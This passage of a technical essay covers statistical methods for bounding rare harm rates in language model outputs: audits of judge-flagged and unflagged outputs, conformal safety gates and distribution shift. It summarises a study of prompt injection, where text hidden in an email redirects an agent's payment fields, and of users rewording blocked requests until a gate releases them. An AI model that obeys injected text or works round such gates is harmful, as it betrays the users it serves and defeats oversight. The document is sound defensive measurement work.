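The developer can escalate difficult cases to a more careful panel, whose verdicts then define harm, and treat the ordinary reviewers as another proxy. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any biased evaluator, including crowdworkers. Suppose ordinary reviewers catch 80% of what the panel considers harmful and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. At θ = 2%, a large set of reviewer labels could make each panel verdict worth about 2.5 panel verdicts used alone, a larger gain than either judge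 achieves.

Some people will still reject the panel's standard, but the developer can show them how much the bound depends on it. Suppose three people review each of 1,000 outputs. All three call 8 outputs harmful, at least two call 20 harmful, and at least one calls 45 harmful. The corresponding 95% upper bounds on the harm rate are 1.4%, 2.9% and 5.7%. Someone who thinks one informed objection is enough to call an output harmful can use the 5.7% bound. That bound also holds under any other definition of harm, as long as at least one of the three reviewers always flags an output that is harmful under that definition.

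## Rare harms and where to spend trusted labels

Most examples so far have used a harm rate of 2%, but the same judge is much less informative when harm is rarer than one in a thousand. At θ = 2%, 92% of Judge B's flags are correct. At θ = 0.05%, a million outputs contain 500 harmful ones. Judge B flags 300 of these and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 23% of its flags are correct. The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 998,700 unflagged ones, a rate of about one in 5,000. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 randomly drawn unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

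False alarms outnumber correct flags when f(1 − θ) > sθ, which for Judge B means any harm rate below about 0.17%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations are false. Misses are harder to notice because reviewing a judge's flags never reveals them. A judge with a sensitivity of 30% leaves 70% of the harm in the unflagged traffic.

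### A two-part audit

The earlier bound on harm among flagged and unflagged outputs used one random sample of trusted labels. A developer can instead draw a separate random sample from each group and choose its size. Let a = P(H = 1 | J = 1) be the harm rate among flagged outputs and b = P(H = 1 | J = 0) the rate among unflagged ones. Then

θ = ra + (1 − r)b.

If the judge has labelled every output in the population, the developer knows r exactly. Let a⁺ and b⁺ be exact Clopper–Pearson upper bounds with error levels δ₁ and δ₂ that add up to δ. By a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

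θ ≤ ra⁺ + (1 − r)b⁺.

This holds for any judge, however poor. If the judge has labelled only a sample of the traffic, the developer also needs a bound on r and must allocate part of δ to that bound.

Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of outputs. Reviewers label 500 flagged outputs and find 150 harmful, then label 3,000 unflagged outputs and find none. With δ = 5% split equally:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
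|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful among those labelled | 150 of 500 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Upper bound on the group's harm rate | 34.2% | 0.123% |
| Estimated contribution to θ | 0.15% | 0% |
| Upper bound on the contribution | 0.171% | 0.122% |

The estimate is 0.15% and the upper bound is about 0.29%. If the developer had instead drawn all 3,500 outputs at random and found five harmful ones, about the number expected at this harm rate, the bound would be about 0.30%. The two-part audit barely lowers the bound, even though the harm rate among flagged outputs is 200 times the estimated rate for all outputs, but it gives the developer 150 examples of harm to learn from instead of five.

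The unflagged outputs account for 85% of the gap between the estimate and the bound. Reviewers found no harm in the 3,000 they checked, but up to 0.1% of all outputs could still be both harmful and unflagged, at 95% confidence for that group alone. The judge could therefore be missing two fifths of all harm. One harmful output among those 3,000 would raise the estimate as much as 33 more among the 500 flagged outputs reviewed, and would raise the bound to about 0.36%.

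| Change to the audit | 95% upper bound on θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29% |
| 5,000 flagged labels, 1,500 harmful | 0.28% |
| 10,000 unflagged labels, none harmful | 0.21% |
| 30,000 unflagged labels, none harmful | 0.18% |
| Proof that 60% of outputs cannot be harmful | 0.22% |

The last row uses a conservative proxy. For example, if the harm is wrong advice about drug doses, outputs that mention no drug or treatment might be harmless by definition. The developer could then draw all 3,000 unflagged labels from the remaining 39.5% of outputs. Without proof that some outputs are harmless, a more sensitive judge would barely lower the bound unless it flagged a large share of outputs, because the unflagged group would otherwise be almost as big.

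No amount of labelling would bring the bound much below 0.15%, because the harm in flagged outputs is real. A gate that withholds every flagged output removes that harm. The harm rate among released outputs is then b, and the 3,000 labels on unflagged outputs are enough to bound it at 0.10%. With such a gate, the developer should spend the whole budget on unflagged outputs, which would lower the bound to 0.086% if reviewers again found no harm.

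### Sampling by judge score

If the judge gives scores, the developer can review each output with a probability that rises with its risk score, then weight each label by one over that probability to remove the bias from uneven sampling. The ideal design would sample only harmful outputs, but *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that this would require knowing the labels in advance.

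Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. Dobi and colleagues make an item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so low-scoring items can still be selected. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. A worse risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence intervals by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as they were with the plain score, because a few items then had very large weights.

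These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which can fail badly when harm is rare. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, the dataset and label count are close to those in the worked case. Three methods used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 65%, 82% and 63% of the time. Intervals from uniform random sampling contained it 92% of the time.

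Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is the rarity of fraud, made worse by cases that the model confidently misclassified. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. A sample that misses these cases makes both the estimate and its standard error too small. To guard against this, the methods mixed in uniform sampling at half weight, but the uniform half of the 3,560 labels would include none of the 39 about 61% of the time.

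An exact bound must cover the case where all the harm lies in the least-sampled outputs. Suppose that in every draw, each output has at least a fraction τ of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. Each draw then finds a harmful output with probability at least τθ. If n independent draws find none,

θ ≤ (1 − δ^(1/n))/τ.

With 3,500 draws and τ = 1/2 this is 0.17%, twice the bound from uniform sampling. When reviewers find no harm, favouring high scores therefore loosens any bound that assumes nothing about the scores. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) replaces the normal approximation with betting-based evidence and lets the chance of labelling an item depend on its features. Its prevalence example is diabetes, which is far more common than the harms considered here.

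### Stratified prediction-powered inference

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide outputs into groups, or strata, and apply tuned prediction-powered inference separately in each. They then average the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the population. In their experiments on real data, the groups were ten ranges of the judge's score. If the groups are flagged and unflagged outputs and the judge's label is 0 or 1, the label is constant within each group, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is the same as in the two-part audit.

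For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when group k receives labels in proportion to wₖσₖ. The weight wₖ is the group's share of outputs, and σₖ is the standard deviation of H − λₖJ within the group, where λₖ is the weight on the judge. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge gave about as narrow an interval as 600 human ratings alone.

Nobody knows σₖ before collecting labels, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. This is risky when harm is rare. In the worked case, suppose the judge puts the harm rate at 30% among flagged outputs and 0.001% among unflagged ones. The rule would assign about 1,470 of the 3,500 labels to flagged outputs. If the true unflagged rate were 0.05%, the best number for flagged outputs would be about 330. With the judge's allocation, the exact bound would rise from 0.29% to 0.34%,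 even if reviewers still found no unflagged harm.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 19 question-answering systems. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence, rather than in proportion to each score group's size, lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated every answer in its top group as almost certainly good, so that group received five labels instead of 25, but human raters accepted only 77% of the answers in that group.

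Liu and colleagues also found that, with ten score groups, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average of the human labels. That advice suits fairly common outcomes. In the worked case, proportional sampling would give the flagged outputs only 17 or 18 labels. If five of 17 flagged outputs in the sample were harmful and no unflagged ones were, the two-part bound would be about 0.39%.

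For a safety claim, the main drawback of stratified prediction-powered inference is that its guarantee is asymptotic, as Fisch and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked case, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.17% because it again assigns zero variance to a group with no observed harm. If the unflagged harm rate were 0.05%, θ would be 0.20%. Samples of 3,000 would contain no unflagged harm 22% of the time, and in those cases the normal bound would almost always be too low. Choosing the allocation from a first batch of labels can cause further errors. When Liu and colleagues did this and pooled all the labels, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

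Exact bounds for each group avoid the approximation but quickly become loose as the number of groups grows. Suppose reviewers label 350 outputs in each of ten equal groups and find no harm. Ten separate bounds, each with a tenth of δ, combine into a bound of 1.5% on the overall harm rate. Because the sampling is proportional, pooling all 3,500 labels also gives a valid bound, 0.086%. For an exact bound on a rare harm, two or three groups are probably enough.

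### Sampling one prompt many times

Another way to look for rare harm is to generate many answers to the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of harm for each prompt by sampling from a second model that is more likely to give harmful answers and reweighting the results. Its tests used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful if an automated judge scored it at least 0.75.

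Because θ is an average over prompts, extra answers to the same prompts can't replace a sample of different ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces harm and the others never do. One answer to each of 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of revealing the problem. A hundred answers to each of 30 random prompts also make 3,000 answers, but have only a 3% chance of revealing it.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) bounds how soon harm appears when a model is sampled repeatedly. Let T be the position of the first generation for a prompt that a classifier labels unsafe. For a new prompt X, the method gives a number L(X) such that T ≥ L(X) with probability at least 1 − α, minus an allowance for sampling error.

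1. A model predicts quantiles of T from the prompt.
2. For each calibration prompt, the developer decides at random, before seeing any answers, whether to skip it or to generate answers up to a predicted quantile of T, with a cap. Generation stops early if an answer is unsafe.
3. The developer weights each sampled prompt by one over its chance of selection and estimates how often an unsafe answer arrives before the predicted number. The method then uses the highest quantile level for which this share stays within α at every lower level.

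The answers to a prompt can depend on each other, as when an attacker keeps adjusting a jailbreak, but the prompts must be independent draws from one distribution. Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They defined harm using the Detoxify classifier with a cutoff of 0.5. Coverage was close to the 90% target.

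The coverage guaranteed by the theorem is lower, at most 86.8% with the roughly 19,900 calibration prompts in that test and 95% confidence, and only about 72% if the largest weight is 10. The theorem also bounds the time until Detoxify first flags an answer, so a harmful answer that Detoxify misses could come earlier.

The method bounds a rare harm rate only loosely. If L(X) is at least 2 for every prompt, the guarantee implies that the probability of an unsafe first answer is at most 10% plus the allowance. The failures could all be prompts that produce harm on the first answer. Just reducing the allowance to 0.1 percentage points would take about 21 million calibration prompts, even with the best possible weights.

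Nazeri and colleagues complement Clopper–Pearson bounds for one prompt with a search of the tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token, and the model outputs that token's exact probability. The search favours branches that are both likely and close to a "harmful" direction in the model's internal activations. When the safety oracle marks a partial answer as harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so the search adds that branch's probability to a running total. This total never exceeds the prompt's true chance of harm. It needs no confidence level, and a poor search direction only makes it smaller.

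A safety claim needs an upper bound, but the search gives only a lower one. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B answered a request for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The search proved that the chance of harm was at least 4 in 100 million, while ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens gave an upper bound of 9.2%. The search can show harm is possible when sampling finds none, but its lower bound can be very loose. For a bank-robbery prompt where 8.6% of sampled answers were harmful, Clopper–Pearson gave a lower bound of 2.4% and the search gave about 4 in a billion.

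In most of these tests, a keyword list defined harm. The Wi-Fi test counted any answer that named one of three packages as harmful. One of the three was Scapy, a general network tool, so even a warning against using Scapy would count. Nazeri and colleagues bound harm for single prompts and leave distributions of prompts to future work. To bound the deployment-wide rate, a developer would need upper bounds for a random sample of real prompts and an allowance for the prompts outside the sample.

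### Published rates from deployed systems

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that detecting a useful share of such conversations means accepting some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

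The post gives no false-alarm rate, miss rate, sample size or margin of error, and warns that the estimates may change materially. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI corrected the estimates for detection errors. If 0.05% were a raw flag rate, 30% of flags were correct and the system caught half of the true cases, the true rate would be 0.03%. If instead 90% of flags were correct and the system caught 30% of true cases, the true rate would be 0.15%. The published figures therefore don't bound the true rate from above or below. Auditing unflagged messages would help with the upper bound. To show with 95% confidence that missed cases make up at most another 0.05% of messages, reviewers would need to read about 6,000 random unflagged messages and find no cases.

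The figures also don't measure harmful answers. OpenAI estimates that its update made responses fall short of its guidelines 65% less often in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

Pinterest's method comes closer to a two-part audit, because people check a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. Their labels let Pinterest estimate the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of the language model that labels the content. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies a correction once the estimated false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below that threshold would take about 30,000 randomly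 drawn harmless items with no false alarms.

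## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Every bound so far applies to the population that supplied the labels. A developer who calibrates in March and runs the model all summer will have different users, new attacks and perhaps a new version of the judge. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Whether a guarantee still holds after a shift depends on what has stayed the same.

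### Four kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs X changes but the distribution of harm and scores given X stays the same. For example, medical questions might grow from 10% to 30% of traffic while the model answers them just as it used to.

Under label shift, the prevalence of harm θ changes, but the distribution of outputs within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same, so the judge's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f do not change. This might happen when a familiar jailbreak becomes more popular.

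The judge's error rates can also change, because someone updated the judge or because harmful outputs now take a form that it misses more often. Finally, people or models can adapt to the judge or the gate. Moving the gate's threshold then changes the distribution of outputs that reach the gate.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Harm and scores for each kind of input | Weighted calibration; separate limits for each kind of input |
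| Prevalence of harm | Scores and flags among harmful outputs, and among harmless ones | Error-rate inversion; a limit on the share of harmful outputs released |
| Judge's error rates | Perhaps only the definition of harm | Bounds from new trusted labels |
| Behaviour that adapts to the gate | Nothing, unless the developer controls the change | Bounds from new trusted labels, for as long as behaviour stays put |

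A conservative proxy is the most robust to these changes. If J ≥ H follows from the definition of the harm, the flag rate in a fresh sample of deployed outputs still bounds the harm rate after any of them. A threshold calibrated on old outputs has no such guarantee, because correct labels on old outputs give no information about how new ones will score.

### Weights for a new mix of inputs

Suppose a gate releases harmful answers to 11% of medical questions and 1% of all others. When medical questions are 10% of traffic, harmful releases are 2% of outputs. When medical questions are 30% of traffic, harmful releases rise to 4% of outputs, although neither the model nor the gate has changed.

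Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for this without new labels. Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more common input x is in deployment than in calibration. Here it is 30/10 = 3 for medical questions and 70/90 = 0.78 for the rest. The weighted p-value for a new output, in the form that Lu and colleagues use, is

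p = [w(Xₙ₊₁) + Σ w(Xᵢ)] / [w(Xₙ₊₁) + w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ)],

where the sum in the numerator runs over harmful calibration outputs that look at least as safe as the new one. As before, the gate releases the output if p ≤ α.

The proof adapts the earlier rank argument. Suppose someone knows all n + 1 examples but not which of them is new. Each possible order, with the new example last, has probability proportional to that last example's weight, a property Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Example i is therefore the new one with probability w(Xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights, which is 1/(n + 1) when the weights are equal. If the new output is harmful, p is the total probability of the examples that rank at least as high as it does, so p ≤ α with probability at most α.

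With 500 calibration outputs and a 2% limit, the unweighted gate can tolerate up to nine harmful calibration outputs that look at least as safe as the new one. If the new output isn't medical, the weighted gate can tolerate up to eleven when none of them is medical, but only three when they all are. A new medical output has a weight of 3 itself, so the weighted gate can then tolerate only two harmful medical ones.

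Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

In this example the effective sample size is about 346 out of 500. If medical questions had made up only 1% of the calibration set, their weight would be 30 and the effective sample size would be 53. The gate would also have to withhold every medical answer, because with a calibration set of 500, any input with a weight above about 10 has p > 2% even when no harmful output in the set looks as safe. Reweighting cannot help with an input that could never occur in calibration, because its weight would be infinite. *KMM-CP* (2026), a more recent method for obtaining the weights in practice, also requires calibration to cover everything deployment can contain.

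### When the weights are estimates

Developers rarely know w. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployed ones, which requires only unlabelled inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability q of coming from deployment, the odds q/(1 − q) are proportional to w, and the constant of proportionality cancels in the p-value.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five features, resampling the test data to shift two of the features. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the true weights, and 91.0% with estimated weights. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more across random splits than coverage did without a shift, by about as much as expected from the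 smaller effective sample size.

However, the guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimated. Suppose the developer estimates that 20% of deployed questions are medical when 30% are, and all of the gate's harmful releases are medical. A gate calibrated to a 2% harm rate will then have a true rate of 3%. In general, the true rate can exceed the limit by a factor as large as the largest ratio of true to estimated weight. Lu and colleagues therefore describe their weighted version as asymptotic, and Jin and Egami's guarantee also becomes asymptotic when the weights must be estimated.

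Text is also very different from five numerical features. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to evaluate several versions of a chatbot using one version's answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They weighted each answer by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. For a clone of the original version, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100% of the sample, but it was 26% because the computed probabilities were unreliable. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size rose above 80%, but the weighted estimates ordered only 47% of pairs of versions correctly, no better than guessing.

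Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage, since the original version rarely gave the kinds of answers the others typically give. A high effective sample size rules out a few enormous weights dominating the sample, but the weights can still be wrong.

### Assuming the worst

Without usable weights, a developer can allow for the worst case, using total variation distance as in the earlier correction for wrong labels. If d is the distance between the calibration and deployment populations, a gate calibrated at α has an expected rate of harmful releases of at most

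α + d

in deployment. To keep the original limit, the developer calibrates at α − d.

For a rare harm, this bound is nearly always too loose. In the medical example, d is 20 percentage points, so the bound is 22% when the true rate is 4%. If the limit is 2%, the bound reaches it by the time 2% of traffic is of a new kind.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more refined bound that suits gradual drift. The developer gives each calibration example a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually lower for older examples. The excess over α is then at most

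Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of examples and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. These weights don't depend on the data, so if there was no drift after all, the usual guarantee holds exactly. Density-ratio weights lack this safety net, as Barber and colleagues point out. But a 2% limit requires a total weight of at least 49. If each example counts for slightly less than the one after it, the weights can therefore halve no faster than about every 34 examples, and faster drift than that will outrun the method.

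Finding d is the harder problem. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without access to the two densities. Two samples of long prompts will share almost no prompts, so they look completely different even when they come from the same population. Barber and colleagues show that comparing the scores instead of the full data is enough, and this usually shrinks the distance. For a gate, the score to compare is W, which is the safety score of a harmful output and −∞ for a harmless one. To measure how W has shifted, the developer needs to know which deployed outputs are harmful, and with enough of those labels it could recalibrate instead.

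Newer methods mostly change how they measure distance:

- *When Environments Shift* (2026) sets out versions that protect against every population within a chosen radius. When total variation is the measure, the correction is again to subtract the radius.
- *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes that the two populations can be matched up so that no value moves by more than η, and then adds η to the threshold. Applied to W, this covers harmful outputs that start to look slightly safer. It can't cover a rise in the harm rate, because some harmless outputs would then have to match harmful ones, at an infinite distance.
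- *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which never exceeds total variation. In one of its examples the total-variation allowance approaches 2, which is useless for a probability, while the new bound still gives 90% coverage in large samples.

The first two papers take the radius as given, so the developer has to justify a number that the calibration data can't supply. The optimal-transport paper uses unlabelled deployment data instead. This helps when the inputs have changed, but unlabelled data can't rule out that different outputs are now harmful.

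### Which correction survives

Judge A (s = 0.9, f = 0.04) shows how a change in prevalence differs from a change in error rates. The developer measured its error rates when θ was 2%. Suppose θ then rises to 5% while s and f stay the same. The flag rate rises to 0.04 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 8.3%. Error-rate inversion gives (8.3% − 4%)/0.86 = 5.0%, which is correct.

Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's old average error of 3.72 points and gives 4.6%. That average error has changed, because there are now more harmful outputs to miss and fewer harmless ones to flag by mistake. The tuned version does much worse, giving 2.8%, because it starts from the old harm rate of 2% and adds only 0.31 times the rise in the flag rate. Lee and colleagues prove that, in general, inversion with known error rates stays unbiased under this kind of shift while the alternatives become biased.

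Now suppose that s also falls to 0.6. The flag rate is 6.8%, and inversion with the old error rates reports 3.3%.

| Deployment | True θ | Flag rate | Inversion | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | 2% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| More harm, same error rates | 5% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| More harm, and s falls to 0.6 | 5% | 6.8% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

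The judge's overall sensitivity can change even if the judge stays the same, because it depends on the mix of harms. Suppose the judge catches 50% of medical harm and 95% of other harm. Its overall sensitivity is 90% if one ninth of harmful outputs are medical and 60% if seven ninths are. A change in the mix of inputs can therefore make inversion invalid, even though inversion is the method that handles a change in prevalence.

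If the true error rates become s′ and f′, inversion with the old ones is off by

[(f′ − f)(1 − θ) + (s′ − s)θ] / (s − f).

When harm is rare, a change in f affects the estimated harm rate far more than an equal change in s. In the earlier example, a one-point fall in Judge A's false-alarm rate more than halved the estimate.

No check that uses only unlabelled data is certain to detect the fall in sensitivity. The developer would see the same 6.8% flag rate if θ were 3.3% and the judge's error rates had not changed. Even the texts could be identical in the two cases, for example if regulators have withdrawn a drug since calibration and advice that used to be harmless is now harmful. Monitoring the inputs and the judge's scores is worthwhile because many shifts show up there, but finding no shift is weak evidence that the error rates have held.

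Landesberg and Narayan instead label a small sample from each new model or time period and test whether the judge's corrected scores are still right on average. In their benchmark, a correction learned on the original chatbot passed this test for three other versions. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, overstating its average quality by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so they did not test whether the correction carried over to human judgement.

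That error was large. Such an audit needs far more labels when the harm is rare. If the true rate is 5% rather than 3.3%, a test at the 5% level on 200 labeled random outputs from deployment would miss the difference about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 750 labels, and a developer with that many can bound θ from them directly.

Model comparisons can also be misleading after a passed audit. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference between the judges' performance on two models. Yet applying each judge's error rates on one model to both put the first model 5.7 or 8.9 points behind the second, depending on the judge, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. The confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

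Prevalence has a simpler effect on a gate calibrated with trusted labels. The rate of harmful releases is θ times the share of harmful outputs that the gate releases. If only θ changes, from 2% to 5%, harmful releases become 2.5 times as common. A limit on P(released | H = 1) is unaffected, because it concerns only harmful outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version for label shift that weights outputs by label. Here the weights would be 2.5 for harmful outputs and 0.97 for harmless ones, but the developer has to know the new θ to compute them. With these weights and a 1% limit, the gate could allow one harmful release among 500 calibration outputs instead of four.

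### Guarantees for each group

A limit on the overall harm rate can hide a higher rate within one group. If the group makes up a share p of traffic, an overall limit of α allows a harm rate of up to α/p within it, because all the harm might fall there. In the earlier drug-dose example, p was 5%, so a 2% limit allowed a 40% harm rate on drug-dose questions. A change in the traffic mix can then push the overall rate over the limit. If drug-dose questions double to 10% of traffic and their harm rate stays at 40%, the overall rate doubles to 4%.

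If a developer sets a separate threshold for each group and keeps the harm rate within each group to at most 2%, the overall rate also stays within 2% however the group shares change, because it is an average of the group rates. The developer doesn't need to estimate weights, but every group needs at least 49 calibration outputs of its own for the average guarantee, or 149 for 95% confidence. The overall rate can still exceed 2% if the outputs within a group change.

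*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents that use tools. An agent that pays an invoice fills in several fields, such as an amount and an account number. An attacker may hide text in an email to redirect the payment, which is called prompt injection. The paper groups fields by role, such as "target" for recipients and accounts, "credential" for passwords, and "content" for the body of a message. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the gate lets the new value through. The gate scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and conformal risk control sets a separate threshold for each role.

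Target fields were about 12% of all fields in the tests, so a 1% limit on all fields together could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, a gate with a single 10% limit kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

Credential fields were too rare to have their own limit. A 1% bound at 95% confidence requires 299 clean cases, but there were at most 22 credential fields in any calibration set and only about 91 across all six models. Rahman and colleagues pooled them with other high-risk roles, so the guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to credential fields alone.

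They then held the thresholds fixed and changed the conditions. In one set of tests, they used eight combinations of new attacks and new models. In another, they calibrated on three of the four areas in AgentDojo (banking, office work, Slack and travel) and tested on the fourth, for each of six models. The table gives the share of conditions in which violations of target fields stayed within 2%.

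| Thresholds fixed before the change | New attacks and models | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, one per role | 100% | 24 of 24 |
| Chosen without conformal calibration, one per role | 100% | 19 of 24 |
| Conformal, one for all fields | 57.5% | 12 of 24 |
| Chosen without conformal calibration, one for all fields | 65.6% | 14 of 24 |

Most of the benefit came from separating the roles. Conformal calibration added some benefit on new tools, but with a single threshold it did slightly worse than no calibration. Rahman and colleagues call these results empirical compliance because no theorem covers thresholds carried over to a new population.

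The per-role gate was probably robust partly because it was strict. With a 2% limit, it allowed no violations in the eight attack and model conditions, so its violation rate could have risen considerably without exceeding the limit. It also blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless fields. Agents completed 9.9% of tasks when the gate rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it restored trusted values, compared with 35.1% without a defence. These figures come from replayed recordings, in which an agent can't find another way to finish the task.

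In a harder test, Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text that the detector compares. A single threshold set on ordinary attacks then allowed 4.8% violations on average and 60% at worst. The per-role gate stayed below 0.1%, but with the weakest detector it interfered with 84% of harmless fields. The gate had also been recalibrated on the new attacks, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well a per-role threshold would limit violations if nobody noticed the new attack.

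Their drift experiment also shows how loose the total-variation bound can be. As they added noise to the detector, a fixed per-role threshold stayed within the 2% limit until the total-variation distance reached about 0.41, where the bound allows up to 43%.

The low violation rates also depend on how common attacks are. In these benchmarks, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, but in ordinary use the share would be tiny. A gate could then meet a 2% limit across all target fields while letting through most of the attacked ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a limit that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

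### Behaviour that adapts to the gate

Attackers can react to the gate. Suppose it releases 5% of harmful outputs, and a user rewords each blocked request and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40%. The gate still performs as calibrated on each output, but harmful requests reach it much more often, and persistent users will learn which wordings work. Training a model against a judge can have a similar effect, as it did in the runs with Jev and WildGuard.

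*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies people who alter their inputs in response to a conformal system. Part of its analysis covers repeated alterations that settle into a stable pattern. Stability may be a reasonable assumption for loan applicants who adjust their forms, but it is less reasonable for attackers who keep inventing new methods.

The problem is easier when the developer causes the shift, for example by replacing an old model with a retrained one. The developer can compute how likely each model is to give any answer, so the weights are known in principle. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far a new model may depart from an old one known to be safe.

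They cap the new model's probability for each answer a to a prompt x at β times the old model's, then rescale:

π_β(a | x) = min{π_new(a | x), β·π_old(a | x)} / ψ,

where ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives back the old model and a very large one gives the new model. To sample from the mixture, the system can draw answers from one of the two models and reject some of them at random.

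Suppose there are three possible answers and only C is harmful:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| New model | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Capped, β = 2 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Capped, β = 0.6 | 83% | 15% | 1.7% |

To choose β, the developer starts with a small value and raises it step by step. At each step it weights every old example by π_β/π_old and checks that

(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α,

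where Lᵢ is the loss, between 0 and 1, and w_max is the largest weight a new answer could have. The search ends at the first failure, and the developer uses the last β that passed. With 500 old examples, five of them harmful, β = 2 gives B and C a weight of 4. The left side is then (20 + 4)/504 = 4.8%, which passes a 5% limit. A 2% limit allows β of about 0.6.

The cap also limits harm that an imperfect judge misses. At β = 2, no answer in this example is more than four times as likely as it was under the old model, so the rate of missed harm can grow at most fourfold.

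The theorem bounds the expected loss by α + max(α, 1 − α)·ε rather than by α, because raising β doesn't always raise the risk and the usual conformal proof therefore fails. The term ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one calibration example were replaced. At α = 2% and ε = 1%, the bound is 2.98%.

The theorem assumes that the old model meets the limit, that the two models can give the same answers, and that prompts come from the same distribution as before. The last assumption fails if users start asking different things because the model has changed. Exact weights take too much computation over several rounds of updates, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem doesn't cover the approximation.

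Long answers pose another difficulty. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a cap strict enough for a rare harm would rule it out almost completely.

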